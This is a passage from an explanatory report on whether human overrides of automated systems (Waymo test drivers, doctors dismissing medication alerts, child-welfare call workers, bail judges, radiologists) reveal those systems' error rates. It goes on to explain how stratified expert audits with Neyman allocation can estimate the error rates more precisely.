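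Finally, the simulation checks whether the car would have hit anything and estimates the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hits. Waymo uses four severity classes, from S0, where it expects no injury, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. It scores only the first impact, so it would miss a second collision that the car is pushed into. Schwall and colleagues argue that this matters little, because no later impact was worse than the first in 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles in similar areas.

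A bigger problem for measuring prediction errors is that many of them involve no contact. If an operator had stopped a Waymo from illegally passing a school bus when no child was in its path, the replay would show no contact, and an analyst who tested only for contact would record a correct intervention as unneeded. Counting near misses as well would help with some errors, but not with this one.

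### Replays at Google and Waymo

Google replayed the 69 safety takeovers in its first report to California and found that 13 of them (19%) would have ended in contact with something if the driver had not intervened. Some of the other 56 may also have been needed to prevent a traffic violation or a dangerously close pass.

Schwall and colleagues reported a far lower share for Waymo's driving in Arizona in 2019, where fewer than 0.1% of disengagements led to contact in simulation. Google's 69 included only takeovers that it had classed as safety-related, whereas Schwall and colleagues counted every time a person or the system switched off autonomous mode, and they write that very few of these had to do with safety. The lower share therefore doesn't mean that Waymo's operators had become much more nervous than Google's.

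In the replays, contact followed 27 disengagements. If that was less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 27,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 226 miles. For its testing in California that year, Waymo reported 76 per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. Much of the difference probably comes from the broader definition of disengagement used for the first figure.

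In two of the 20 real contacts over the same miles, an operator took over before the impact, and the replay suggested that the collision would have been moderately worse without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues therefore used the simulated outcomes for these two, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

Keeping the two kinds separate shows which crashes the operators were preventing:

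| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| **Rear-end** | 14 | 2 |
| **Angled**, such as one car turning across another's path | 1 | 14 |
| **Sideswipe** in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| **Head-on** | 0 | 1 |
| **Reversing** | 1 | 1 |
| **Pedestrian or cyclist running into the car** | 1 | 2 |

An operator can brake for a truck that runs a stop sign but can do little to avoid being hit from behind at a red light. A count of real crashes in supervised cars will therefore miss most of the angled collisions that the software might have had on its own. These collisions can be serious, and five of the eight contacts that Waymo rated severe enough to set off an airbag came from simulation.

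A simulated contact does not prove that the software made a wrong prediction. In the head-on case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane. In the replay, the software detected the car, braked fully and stopped, and the car then hit the stationary Waymo at 29 mph. The operator was probably right to take over, but it's hard to identify a wrong prediction. Nearly all of the 47 contacts involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else. To count prediction errors, an analyst would have to review what the software predicted in each case.

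The result in the same case depends on a judgement about how the other driver would have behaved. Waymo assumed that the wrong-way driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved or braked. That's a reasonable assumption about someone driving on the wrong side of the road at night, but if Waymo had assumed a late swerve, the results might not have included this serious collision.

### Checking replays against real driving

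Driverless cars can be used to test replay, because nobody on board can take over and the outcome is real. If replay works, the combined rate of actual and simulated contacts in supervised cars should match the rate of actual contacts when the same software drives the same streets alone. Waymo's supervised cars had 46 of the 47 contacts, or about one every 133,000 miles. At that rate, about half a contact would be expected in the 65,000 driverless miles in the same paper. There was one, in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing down. One crash is too little evidence to confirm or refute the method, and the comparison is weaker still because Waymo extended the driverless period to September 2020 to include that crash.

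Waymo has since driven enough driverless miles for a much better test, but a tester would have to match the software version, the streets and the definition of a contact. Independent tests of this kind seem hard to find. Waymo's behavior models are proprietary, so outside researchers can't simply rerun its replays.

Wang and Zhou's braking model gives a rough idea of how accurate models of other drivers can be. They tested it on 822 takeovers, always on drivers whose data they had left out when fitting it. Over five seconds, the median error in the simulated gap to the vehicle ahead was 1.34 metres when the model was given that vehicle's real movements, and 1.84 metres when those movements also had to be predicted. This is accurate enough to describe how drivers usually follow each other but may not be enough to decide whether two cars touch, since the follower with the 1.0-second response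 in the earlier example stops with only about 1.6 metres to spare.

Waymo now bases its public safety claims mainly on real crashes. Waymo (2023) pointed to two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million miles without a human driver. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a later peer-reviewed study of 56 million such miles. In a post of September 24, 2026, Waymo compared more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas with human benchmarks. It reported 841 (82%) fewer injury-causing crashes, which implies that its cars were in about 185. The count includes crashes regardless of fault.

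These comparisons require an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles, rather than a simulation of what a car would have done without a takeover. The estimate is hard to make because people don't report every crash. Schwall and colleagues cite a federal estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. Underreporting should affect Waymo's figures for injury crashes less than it would affect a count of all contacts.

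Crash data from a driverless fleet can't replace replay for studying overrides, because the fleet has no takeovers to sort into needed and unneeded ones. Waymo still has takeovers in other cars. In July 2026 it said it had begun driving the Hyundai Ioniq 5 autonomously with a specialist present. When a specialist takes over, the company needs a simulation or an expert's judgement to decide whether the car was about to make a mistake.

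## Overrides checked against expert judgement and outcomes

Researchers in medicine, child welfare and criminal justice have compared people's overrides with an expert's judgement or with what happened afterwards. In some settings people overrode wrong predictions noticeably more often than right ones, but in others their overrides were almost unrelated to whether the prediction was wrong.

### Dismissing a medication alert

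A medication alert is a positive prediction, since it flags a drug order as dangerous or unsuitable, for example because of an allergy, an interaction or the dose. A doctor who keeps the order anyway overrides the alert. Here e is the share of alerts that are wrong, d is the share of wrong alerts that doctors dismiss, and f is the share of valid alerts that they dismiss.

These rates leave out every dangerous order that raised no alert. If the software's database lacks an interaction between two drugs, the doctor sees no warning to override. A hospital could also lower its override rate by switching off the alerts doctors ignore most often, including some that patients needed. A driving log is less one-sided because a driver can take over both when the car brakes unnecessarily and when it fails to brake.

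Most medication alerts come from fixed rules rather than models that learn from data. For example, a rule may warn about metformin, a diabetes drug, whenever the patient's estimated kidney function is below 50 millilitres per minute. Such a rule makes the same mistake for every similar patient until someone edits it, so doctors can learn which alerts to ignore. A learned model's mistakes may be harder to anticipate, and doctors might catch fewer of them.

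*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The range of appropriate overrides was even wider for some types of alert, such as drug interactions (0% to 95%). Part of this spread probably comes from the reviewers, because the criteria for appropriateness differed between studies.

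Alerts with high override rates can have very different error rates. In one intensive-care study in the review, clinicians overrode 74.4% of kidney-related alerts, and reviewers judged 27% of those overrides appropriate. If an appropriate override means that the alert was wrong, at least 20% of the alerts were wrong. In another study, clinicians overrode 97.1% of alerts and reviewers judged 87.5% of the overrides appropriate, so at least 85% of the alerts were wrong under the same assumption. The override rate was less than a third higher than in the first study, but the confirmed share of wrong alerts was more than four times as high.

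Some evidence links the reviewers' judgements to real danger. In one of the intensive-care studies, patients had 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 overrides the reviewers judged inappropriate, compared with 2.7 per 100 they judged appropriate. This supports using expert review as the reference label, although reviewers who could see from the chart that a patient was later harmed may have judged the override more harshly.

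### When the alert and the override are both right

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Two pharmacists then reviewed 307 of the overridden alerts, judging both whether the software had followed its rules in displaying each alert and whether the doctor was right to override it.

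They judged that the software had correctly displayed 246 of the alerts and that doctors had appropriately overridden 244. These groups must overlap by at least 183 cases, or 60% of the sample, in which the software worked as intended and the doctor was still right to ignore the alert. Someone checking the software for faults would count these alerts as correct, but someone checking whether they helped the patient would count most of them as errors, so the same override log could correspond to a low or a high error rate.

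The way doctors enter doses was a common cause of unnecessary alerts. For example, a doctor who wants to give 9 milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, has to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software may warn that the patient is getting the same drug twice. Duplicate-drug alerts made up about 80% of all alerts in Riyadh but only 37 of the 307 that the pharmacists reviewed. Weighting each type of alert by its share of all overrides would raise the share of overrides judged appropriate from 79.5% to about 87%.

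An alert type's override rate was not a reliable guide to its quality either. Doctors overrode 64% of egg-allergy alerts and 91% of drug-allergy alerts. The pharmacists agreed with 95% of the egg-allergy overrides they reviewed but only 62% of the drug-allergy ones, so doctors more often overrode the type of alert that more often deserved attention.

Doctors in Riyadh often gave no useful reason for their overrides, which makes the overrides hard to sort by reason. They selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and the most common choice was "physician approved override", which only restates that an override happened. About two-thirds of the 13,461 typed explanations were meaningless, such as a single letter repeated several times.

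### Accepted alerts in Seoul

A study has to review accepted alerts as well as overridden ones to show whether doctors treat right and wrong alerts differently. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed both overridden alerts and alerts that doctors seemed to have accepted in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The software there displays a warning beside the order, and the doctor can carry on without responding. From 39,286 alerts, the researchers chose 20 kinds that doctors often overrode. They sampled 10 overridden and up to 10 accepted cases of each kind, for totals of 200 and 182.

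A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The share was 7.0% among alerts logged as overridden and 7.7% among those logged as accepted. If doctors had been overriding irrelevant alerts and accepting relevant ones, the share would have been much higher in the accepted group. According to the log, d was almost equal to f, and when the two are equal, an override rate contains no information about the error rate.

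But the log had misclassified many of the responses. Doctors often deleted an order after an alert and then re-entered it. The log recorded this as accepting the alert, but Park and colleagues counted it as an override if the same patient got the same prescription within 48 hours. By that definition, doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts.

| Alert | Overridden, by the log | Overridden, by chart review | Total |
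|---|---|---|---|
| **Not relevant** | 186 | 340 | 354 |
| **Relevant** | 14 | 15 | 28 |

According to the log, doctors overrode 53% of the irrelevant alerts in the sample and 50% of the relevant ones. Chart review changed these figures to 96% and 54%. Assuming every logged override was real, doctors went back to their original order in 154 of the 168 cases where they had seemed to accept an irrelevant alert, but in only 1 of the 14 where they had seemed to accept a relevant one. The doctors could apparently tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones, but the software recorded their decisions too early.

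Park and colleagues also judged whether each response was appropriate. Doctors responded appropriately to 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts (96%) but to only 13 of the 28 relevant ones (46%). The overall rate of appropriate responses was high (92.4%) mainly because few alerts were relevant, and a doctor who ignored every alert would have scored about the same.

The gap between 96% and 54% may be overstated. Park and colleagues called an alert relevant only if it suited the patient's condition and had helped the doctor with the order, so the reviewers could have counted a doctor's decision to ignore an alert as evidence that it was irrelevant. The reviewers also often disagreed before they discussed the cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.47 for the relevance of the alerts and 0.28 for the responses, compared with 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed.

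The 7.3% applies only to the sampled alerts, not to the whole department. Park and colleagues chose frequently overridden alerts because they expected these to be less relevant, and they left out drug interactions and other alerts that were hard to judge. These 20 kinds accounted for about 44% of all alerts. The sample also gave each kind roughly equal weight, although the most common appeared nearly eight times as often as the rarest.

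### Doctors who override more

Doctors who override far more alerts than others might be better at spotting wrong ones or just more inclined to dismiss alerts. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) compared these doctors with the others at primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. The alerts warned about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function.

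They sampled 300 overrides by prescribers who had received more than 20 of these alerts in three years, taking 200 from the 25 who overrode most often and 100 from the rest. Removing duplicates, cancelled orders and missing records left 289. The team revised its written criteria until members agreed on over 90% of a trial set. Two reviewers then applied the criteria, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.93.

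The frequent overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts, and reviewers judged 28.4% of those overrides appropriate. The others dismissed 78.9%, of which 31.6% were appropriate. For every 100 alerts, the frequent overriders made about 27 appropriate overrides and 68 inappropriate ones, while the others made about 25 and 54, so about 14 of the 16 extra overrides were inappropriate. If both groups received similar alerts, a hospital's override rate could rise from 79% to 95% only because its doctors had become more dismissive, and the hospital could easily mistake this for a decline in the software.

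Reviewers judged about 35% of overrides by doctors and nurse practitioners appropriate when the prescription was a renewal, but only about 5% when it was new. Someone renewing a prescription can check how the drug has affected the patient's kidneys so far. Most of the appropriate overrides involved patients whose kidney function had dipped temporarily below the threshold or was close to it, cases that a fixed rule handles badly.

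The reason "patient has tolerated this drug in the past" was a poor guide to whether an override was right. It was given for 180 of 250 overrides, and reviewers agreed with 32% of those. The reviewers sometimes couldn't find any evidence of tolerance in the chart.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether people can notice wrong predictions. The county's child-welfare hotline receives reports of possible abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they could see a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as previous contact with child services and the courts. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the case was a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

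The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros for information the county had. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores with corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the actions they had taken. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

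Workers overrode the flag in 34% of all cases marked for mandatory investigation. They overrode it more often, in 43% of cases, when the flag was wrong because the recalculated score was too low, even though overrides required a supervisor's approval.

But that difference is too small to make the override rate a good measure of errors. If one flag in five was wrong, workers would have overridden 43% of the wrong flags (d) and about 32% of the correct ones (f). If the share of wrong flags then doubled to 40%, the override rate would rise only from 34% to about 36%. A busy month or a change of supervisors could easily hide an increase that small.

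Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those where the true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have been mandatory about equally often whatever score they saw, including when the displayed removal-risk score was more than 12 points too low. They didn't respond as clearly to scores that were too high, except among the highest scores. Not all of these decisions are overrides in the strict sense, because a middling score carries no recommendation to override.

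Outcomes after the investigations support the workers' judgement. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and in 15% of the others. This comparison tests the workers' judgement against something besides the recalculated score, but it depends on another official's decision and covers only the cases that workers chose to investigate.

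The reference label here is another prediction by the same model. If the model misjudged a certain kind of family, the displayed and recalculated scores would match, and De-Arteaga and colleagues would count the score as correct. They note that some mismatches arose because information about the adults in a case changed over time, and these aren't mistakes in the original score.

Workers also had good reasons to override an accurate score. The score reflected long-term risk, but the caller might describe an immediate danger or give details that made an investigation unnecessary. The county didn't expect workers to follow the score every time. Many of the 34% of overrides may therefore have been good decisions about cases with correct scores.

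De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers avoided many of the errors. They could hear or read what the caller had reported and look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had time to do so, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired later might be less good at checking the records. The county didn't vary any of these conditions, so the study can't separate their effects.

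### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody saw

Judges in a large mid-Atlantic city also receive an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial, but most of them made poor decisions when they overrode it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

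The outcome was pretrial misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. A single case can't show whether a risk prediction was right. If defendants in a group have a 15% chance of misconduct, releasing them all may be reasonable even though about one in seven will miss court or be arrested. A fair comparison uses the misconduct rates that judges and the algorithm would each produce over many cases.

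Judges also differ in how many people they want to release, and a cautious judge's defendants might commit less misconduct just because she detains more of them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated the misconduct that would have occurred if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

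Answering this requires outcomes that don't exist, because some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail. Leaving them out would bias the comparison if the judges had detained people who were riskier, or less risky, than their scores suggested. The study gets around this in several steps:

1. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so judges saw similar groups of defendants.
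2. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers calculated the share that each judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. They fitted a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates the misconduct rate if the court had released everyone below that score.
4. They repeated this for other risk scores, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate across the range of release rates that judges actually used.

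For all defendants together, the line reached 14.7% misconduct at full release, compared with an actual rate of 15.9% among the people judges released. This suggests that releasing everyone would have slightly lowered the rate. If judges had been detaining the riskiest people, the rate should have risen.

Judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than random release. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so human discretion sometimes added useful information.

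The result depends heavily on the random assignment of judges. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, which would have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%. Extending the lines requires only a weak assumption about defendants with low scores, because some judges released nearly all of them. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, and beyond that point assumed the outcomes most favourable to the judges, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

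The more and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a judge's override rate was not a useful sign of skill. An analyst with only the override log would find it hard to tell a judge who was correcting the algorithm from one who was adding mistakes.

Overrides also changed for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Less skilled judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. This didn't detectably change the misconduct rate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon after. Misconduct barely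 changed in this case either. Someone using the override rate to monitor the algorithm would have wrongly concluded that it got worse after a shocking case and better before an election.

### Comparing radiology AI with radiologists' reports

Radiologists write a report on each scan they read, whether or not an AI system has also examined it. Checking the AI's output against that report for errors therefore takes little extra work, and a disagreement serves much the same purpose as an override. The interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes this comparison as fairly common, although ten participants weren't yet monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage.

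The radiologist's report can also be wrong. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compares both the AI and the routine reports with a separate reference standard for 495 brain scans.

| | AI | Routine reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed bleeds, out of 197** | 8 (4.1%) | 16 (8.1%) |
| **False alarms, out of 298** | 46 (15.4%) | 11 (3.7%) |
| **All errors, out of 495** | 54 (10.9%) | 27 (5.5%) |

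If the AI and the reports were never wrong about the same scan, they would disagree on 81 scans, and the AI would be right in 27 of those. A hospital that treated every disagreement as an AI error would estimate the AI's error rate at 16% instead of the true 11%. If the AI and the reports were wrong together as often as these figures allow, they would share 19 errors and disagree on only 43 scans. The hospital would then estimate an error rate of 9% and miss the 19 shared errors.

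The comparison would be especially misleading for missed bleeds, because the reports missed twice as many as the AI did. If the AI found a bleed that the radiologist had overlooked, the hospital would record the finding as a false alarm. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* includes examples of such bleeds from routine practice. In one, the report left out a small bleed that the AI detected only partly and assigned to the wrong type.

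Agreement is also less informative if the radiologist saw the AI's result first, because radiologists often adopt wrong suggestions, as they did in the mammography experiment. A hospital can avoid this by recording the radiologist's opinion before showing them the AI's result.

Turning a written report into a label can introduce further errors. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, three radiologists divided the written reports among themselves and labelled each by whether it described a bleed, without looking at the scans at this stage. No two of them labelled the same report, so there is no measure of how often they would have disagreed about ambiguous ones.

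Some hospitals record overrides of AI results directly. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms it developed. For four of them, radiologists can accept the result, send it for correction or reject it. Radiologists often reject a result because the scan was too noisy, which may not be the algorithm's fault. They can also use a result without recording a choice, so the log misses some cases.

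One week the monitoring team saw an unexpected jump in responses to a body-composition algorithm. A new user who wanted the results of a kidney-stone algorithm had been responding to the body-composition results by mistake. The team discovered this only by investigating who had responded. An automatic alarm based on the count alone would have misled the team about the cause.

For three algorithms that outline organs or other structures on scans, Mayo also keeps the final outlines after specialists have corrected them. These outlines are more useful than a record of rejections alone, because the team can measure how much the specialists changed and look for the kinds of scan that need the most correction. A car's takeover log has no equivalent data, since the driver's route isn't a corrected version of the software's forecast.

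*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor a commercial bleed detector without waiting for a radiologist. A group of other models is used to estimate how much confidence to place in each of the detector's results. This method can cover every scan, but the other models may make the same mistakes as the detector.

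### Why some overrides are better evidence than others

The workers in Allegheny County and the best bail judges had information that the algorithm didn't, and they used it well. Independent information, time, training and feedback probably explain the differences between settings. No study here tested these factors separately, and the settings also differ in what people were predicting, so this explanation is tentative.

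Independent information seems to matter most. The child-welfare workers could look up records that the faulty tool had read as zeros. A doctor renewing a prescription knew how the patient had responded to it. But extra information can distract people. The bail judges had details that the algorithm didn't use, and the less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct.

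People also need time to use what they know. Bail judges generally decided from a short report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The Seoul doctors worked in a busy emergency department, and some needed a second look at the order before settling on their answer. An override log that closes a case within seconds will not record corrections made on a second look.

The effect of training is harder to assess. The child-welfare workers had practised making decisions without a score, which probably helped them when the score was wrong. Among the bail judges, however, years of experience were not significantly related to skill, and former police officers were less likely to be in the more skilled group. Practice may not help much if people rarely find out when they were wrong.

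That feedback is often missing when someone overrides. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released. A doctor who overrides a kidney warning may not see any damage for months, if at all. A doctor who renews a prescription has more feedback, because the earlier prescription has already shown how the patient reacts to the drug.

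Test drivers have independent information, but little time and little feedback. Their overrides should be better evidence when the car is heading toward a visible obstacle than when it is unclear whether it will yield in time. Companies that already replay takeovers could give drivers some feedback by showing them the results, although a driver who learned that most takeovers were unnecessary might react too slowly the next time one is needed.

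## Combining override counts with sampled expert review

The share of errors that people catch varied so much between hospitals, hotlines and courts that a car company can't use a value from any of them. It can measure its own in two steps. First, it records whether a person overrode each prediction, which sorts the predictions into two *strata*, or groups that it samples separately. Then it draws a random *audit sample* from both strata and has experts decide whether each sampled prediction was right.

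Companies that already review their overrides would also need to review a sample of cases where nobody overrode the system. In driving, this means keeping recordings of uneventful trips. A company that saves only the minute around each takeover has no such recordings to sample.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so nobody learns whether most patients with normal scans had cancer. Begg and Greenes published a correction for the resulting error, now known as verification bias, in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented group of 500 patients:

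| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal** | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| **Normal** | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. Begg and Greenes's correction applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group, which gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 others. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

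An override corresponds to an abnormal scan, and the detection rate d corresponds to the share of cancers the scan caught. A company that reviews only its overrides has less information than these doctors. It has no data on errors in the cases without an override, so d would appear to be 100%.

The correction works only if the choice of cases within each row is effectively random. As de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the correction assumes that the test result is the only reason some patients get the definitive examination and others don't. A company would break this assumption if it filled its second stratum with trips that passengers had complained about. Those trips probably contain more errors than average, so scaling them up to all the driving without overrides would make the estimate of missed errors far too high.

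Experts also need to apply the same standard to both strata. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result were due to have an X-ray, and the others a phone call 7 to 10 days later. Some patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway, and when de Groot and colleagues used them to correct the figures, a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported. A driving audit would have the same flaw if experts studied the software's forecasts after each takeover but checked the other clips only for crashes. They would count a harmless wrong forecast as an error in one stratum and as correct in the other.

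### Weighting each stratum by its size

Once the reviews are in, the estimate of the error rate is

e ≈ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of all predictions that people did and didn't override, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that experts found in each audit sample. If experts draw cases at random within each stratum, this estimate is right on average, whatever the values of d and f.

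In the running example of 100,000 predictions, people overrode 1,095, of which 600 were wrong. The other 98,905 include 400 missed errors. Suppose the company can afford 1,000 reviews and spends 80 on overridden cases and 920 on the rest. The experts would typically find about 44 errors in the first group and 4 in the second, so the estimate is

1.095% × 44/80 + 98.905% × 4/920 ≈ 0.60% + 0.43% = 1.03%

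which is close to the true rate of 1%.

The experts found 48 errors in 1,000 reviews, so an analyst who forgot the weights would report an error rate of 4.8% and conclude that people catch 92% of errors (44 of 48). With the weights, the sample implies about 602 caught errors and 430 missed ones, so the estimate of d is 58%, near the true 60%.

### Dividing the reviews

The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate would typically fall from the truth if the company repeated the audit many times. For two strata it is the square root of

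w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of reviews and p₁ and p₂ are now the true error shares. Each extra review in a stratum reduces that stratum's term, but by less each time. The best split is the one where the next review would help equally in either stratum, because otherwise the company could gain by moving a review from one to the other.

This leads to Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies to the evaluation of AI models on a fixed budget. Each stratum should get a number of reviews proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, a measure of how much its cases differ. If each case is either right or wrong and p is the share that are wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the cases are wrong and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

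| | Overridden | Not overridden |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions** | 1,095 | 98,905 |
| **Share wrong** | 54.8% | 0.40% |
| **Standard deviation** | 0.498 | 0.063 |
| **Size × standard deviation** | 545 | 6,277 |
| **Share of reviews** | 8% | 92% |

The overridden cases vary about eight times as much as the others, but there are ninety times fewer of them. With 1,000 reviews, the best split is therefore about 80 and 920. Other ways of spending the same 1,000 reviews are less precise:

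| Overridden cases reviewed | Other cases reviewed | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **About 11, by chance** (simple random sample) | About 989 | 0.315 |
| **11, fixed in advance** (proportional to size) | 989 | 0.259 |
| **80** | 920 | 0.216 |
| **500** | 500 | 0.282 |
| **900** | 100 | 0.628 |

A simple random sample would need about 2,100 reviews to match the precision of the best split. Estimating the error rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 4,500 reviews with the best split, compared with about 9,500 with simple random sampling.

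Spending 920 reviews on cases without an override is worthwhile, even though the experts expect to find only four errors there, because each of those errors stands for about 108 missed errors in the full log. Each error among the 80 overridden cases stands for about 14. Finding five missed errors instead of four would therefore raise the estimated error rate by 0.11 percentage points, while finding 45 caught errors instead of 44 would raise it by only 0.014. Even at the best split, the cases without an override account for 92% of the variance (the square of the standard error).

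Suppose the company instead reviewed all 1,095 overrides and 1,000 of the other cases. This would remove all the uncertainty about the overrides, but the standard error would fall only from 0.216 to about 0.20. Using 8% of the same 2,095 reviews on overrides and 92% on the other cases would lower it to about 0.15.

Estimating an error rate can take more reviews when cases are chosen because they are likely to be wrong than when they are chosen at random. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to audit 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where errors in the species labels can change how much landowners earn from conservation credits. It tested how many reviews two versions of an earlier auditing method needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points. The version that sampled records in proportion to their predicted chance of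 being wrong typically needed more than 5,000 reviews, while the version that sampled uniformly and used its predictions only to adjust the estimate needed 2,016.

Reviewing overrides is still the quicker way to find faults to fix, and engineers can do that as long as the analyst estimating the error rate has a random sample from both strata.

### Choosing the split before the errors are known

Neyman allocation depends on the error share in each stratum, which the audit is meant to measure. A company can estimate these shares from past reviews or, if it has none, from a small pilot. Choi and colleagues review ten random cases from each stratum, estimate the standard deviations, and use them to divide the remaining reviews. They add half an error to the count and one case to the total, so that a stratum with no errors in the pilot still has an estimated standard deviation above zero.

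In the running example, the ten pilot cases without an override would almost always contain no errors. The adjusted error share is then 0.5/11, or 4.5%, more than ten times the true 0.4%. If half the overridden pilot cases were wrong, the final audit would cover about 35 overridden cases and 965 others. The ideal is 80 overridden cases, but the standard error is still only about 0.23. Because the pilot results affect how many cases the experts review next, pooling them with the later results can introduce bias. Choi and colleagues avoid this by having each pilot case represent only itself and using the second round to estimate the rest.

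Overestimating how many errors people catch reduces precision more. If the company assumed that only one in 100,000 cases without an override was wrong, the formula would assign 635 reviews to overridden cases and 365 to the others. The standard error would then be 0.329, slightly larger than with a simple random sample.

*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports that with real data, too, Neyman allocation based on estimated variation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. Neyman allocation consistently matched or beat it when the estimates came from a separate model and had been calibrated to match actual error rates.

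Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared two ways of sampling answers for human review from 19 question-answering systems. Each system had answered the same 1,000 questions, and people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. The researchers grouped each system's answers by an automatic score and divided 250 human judgements among the groups, either in proportion to group size or according to how much variation the scores predicted. Compared with the first method, the second reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

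In one of the systems where it increased the error, the scores for the top group of answers were close to 1, which implied that nearly all were supported, but people had judged only 77% of them supported. The formula cut the number of judgements for that group from 25 to five despite its many unsupported answers. An analyst who assumes that a lack of overrides means a lack of errors makes the same mistake.

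Liu and colleagues recommend starting with reviews in proportion to group size, which requires no guess about variation. This is sensible when the groups are fairly similar. In the override example, however, the proportional split gives only 11 reviews to the overridden cases, where about half the predictions are wrong. The best split reduces the variance by 30%. The exact number of overridden cases reviewed isn't critical, since either 40 or 160 would give a standard error of about 0.22. A company can safely review more overrides than their share of the log, as long as most of its reviews go to the other cases.

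Lin and colleagues add a safeguard by always giving every stratum some chance of selection. Their method updates its predictions after each review and favours large, uncertain strata. In the Kenyan data, each stratum contains the records with the same species label from the same camera station. The table shows how many reviews their method and random sampling each typically needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, with the same statistical guarantee for both.

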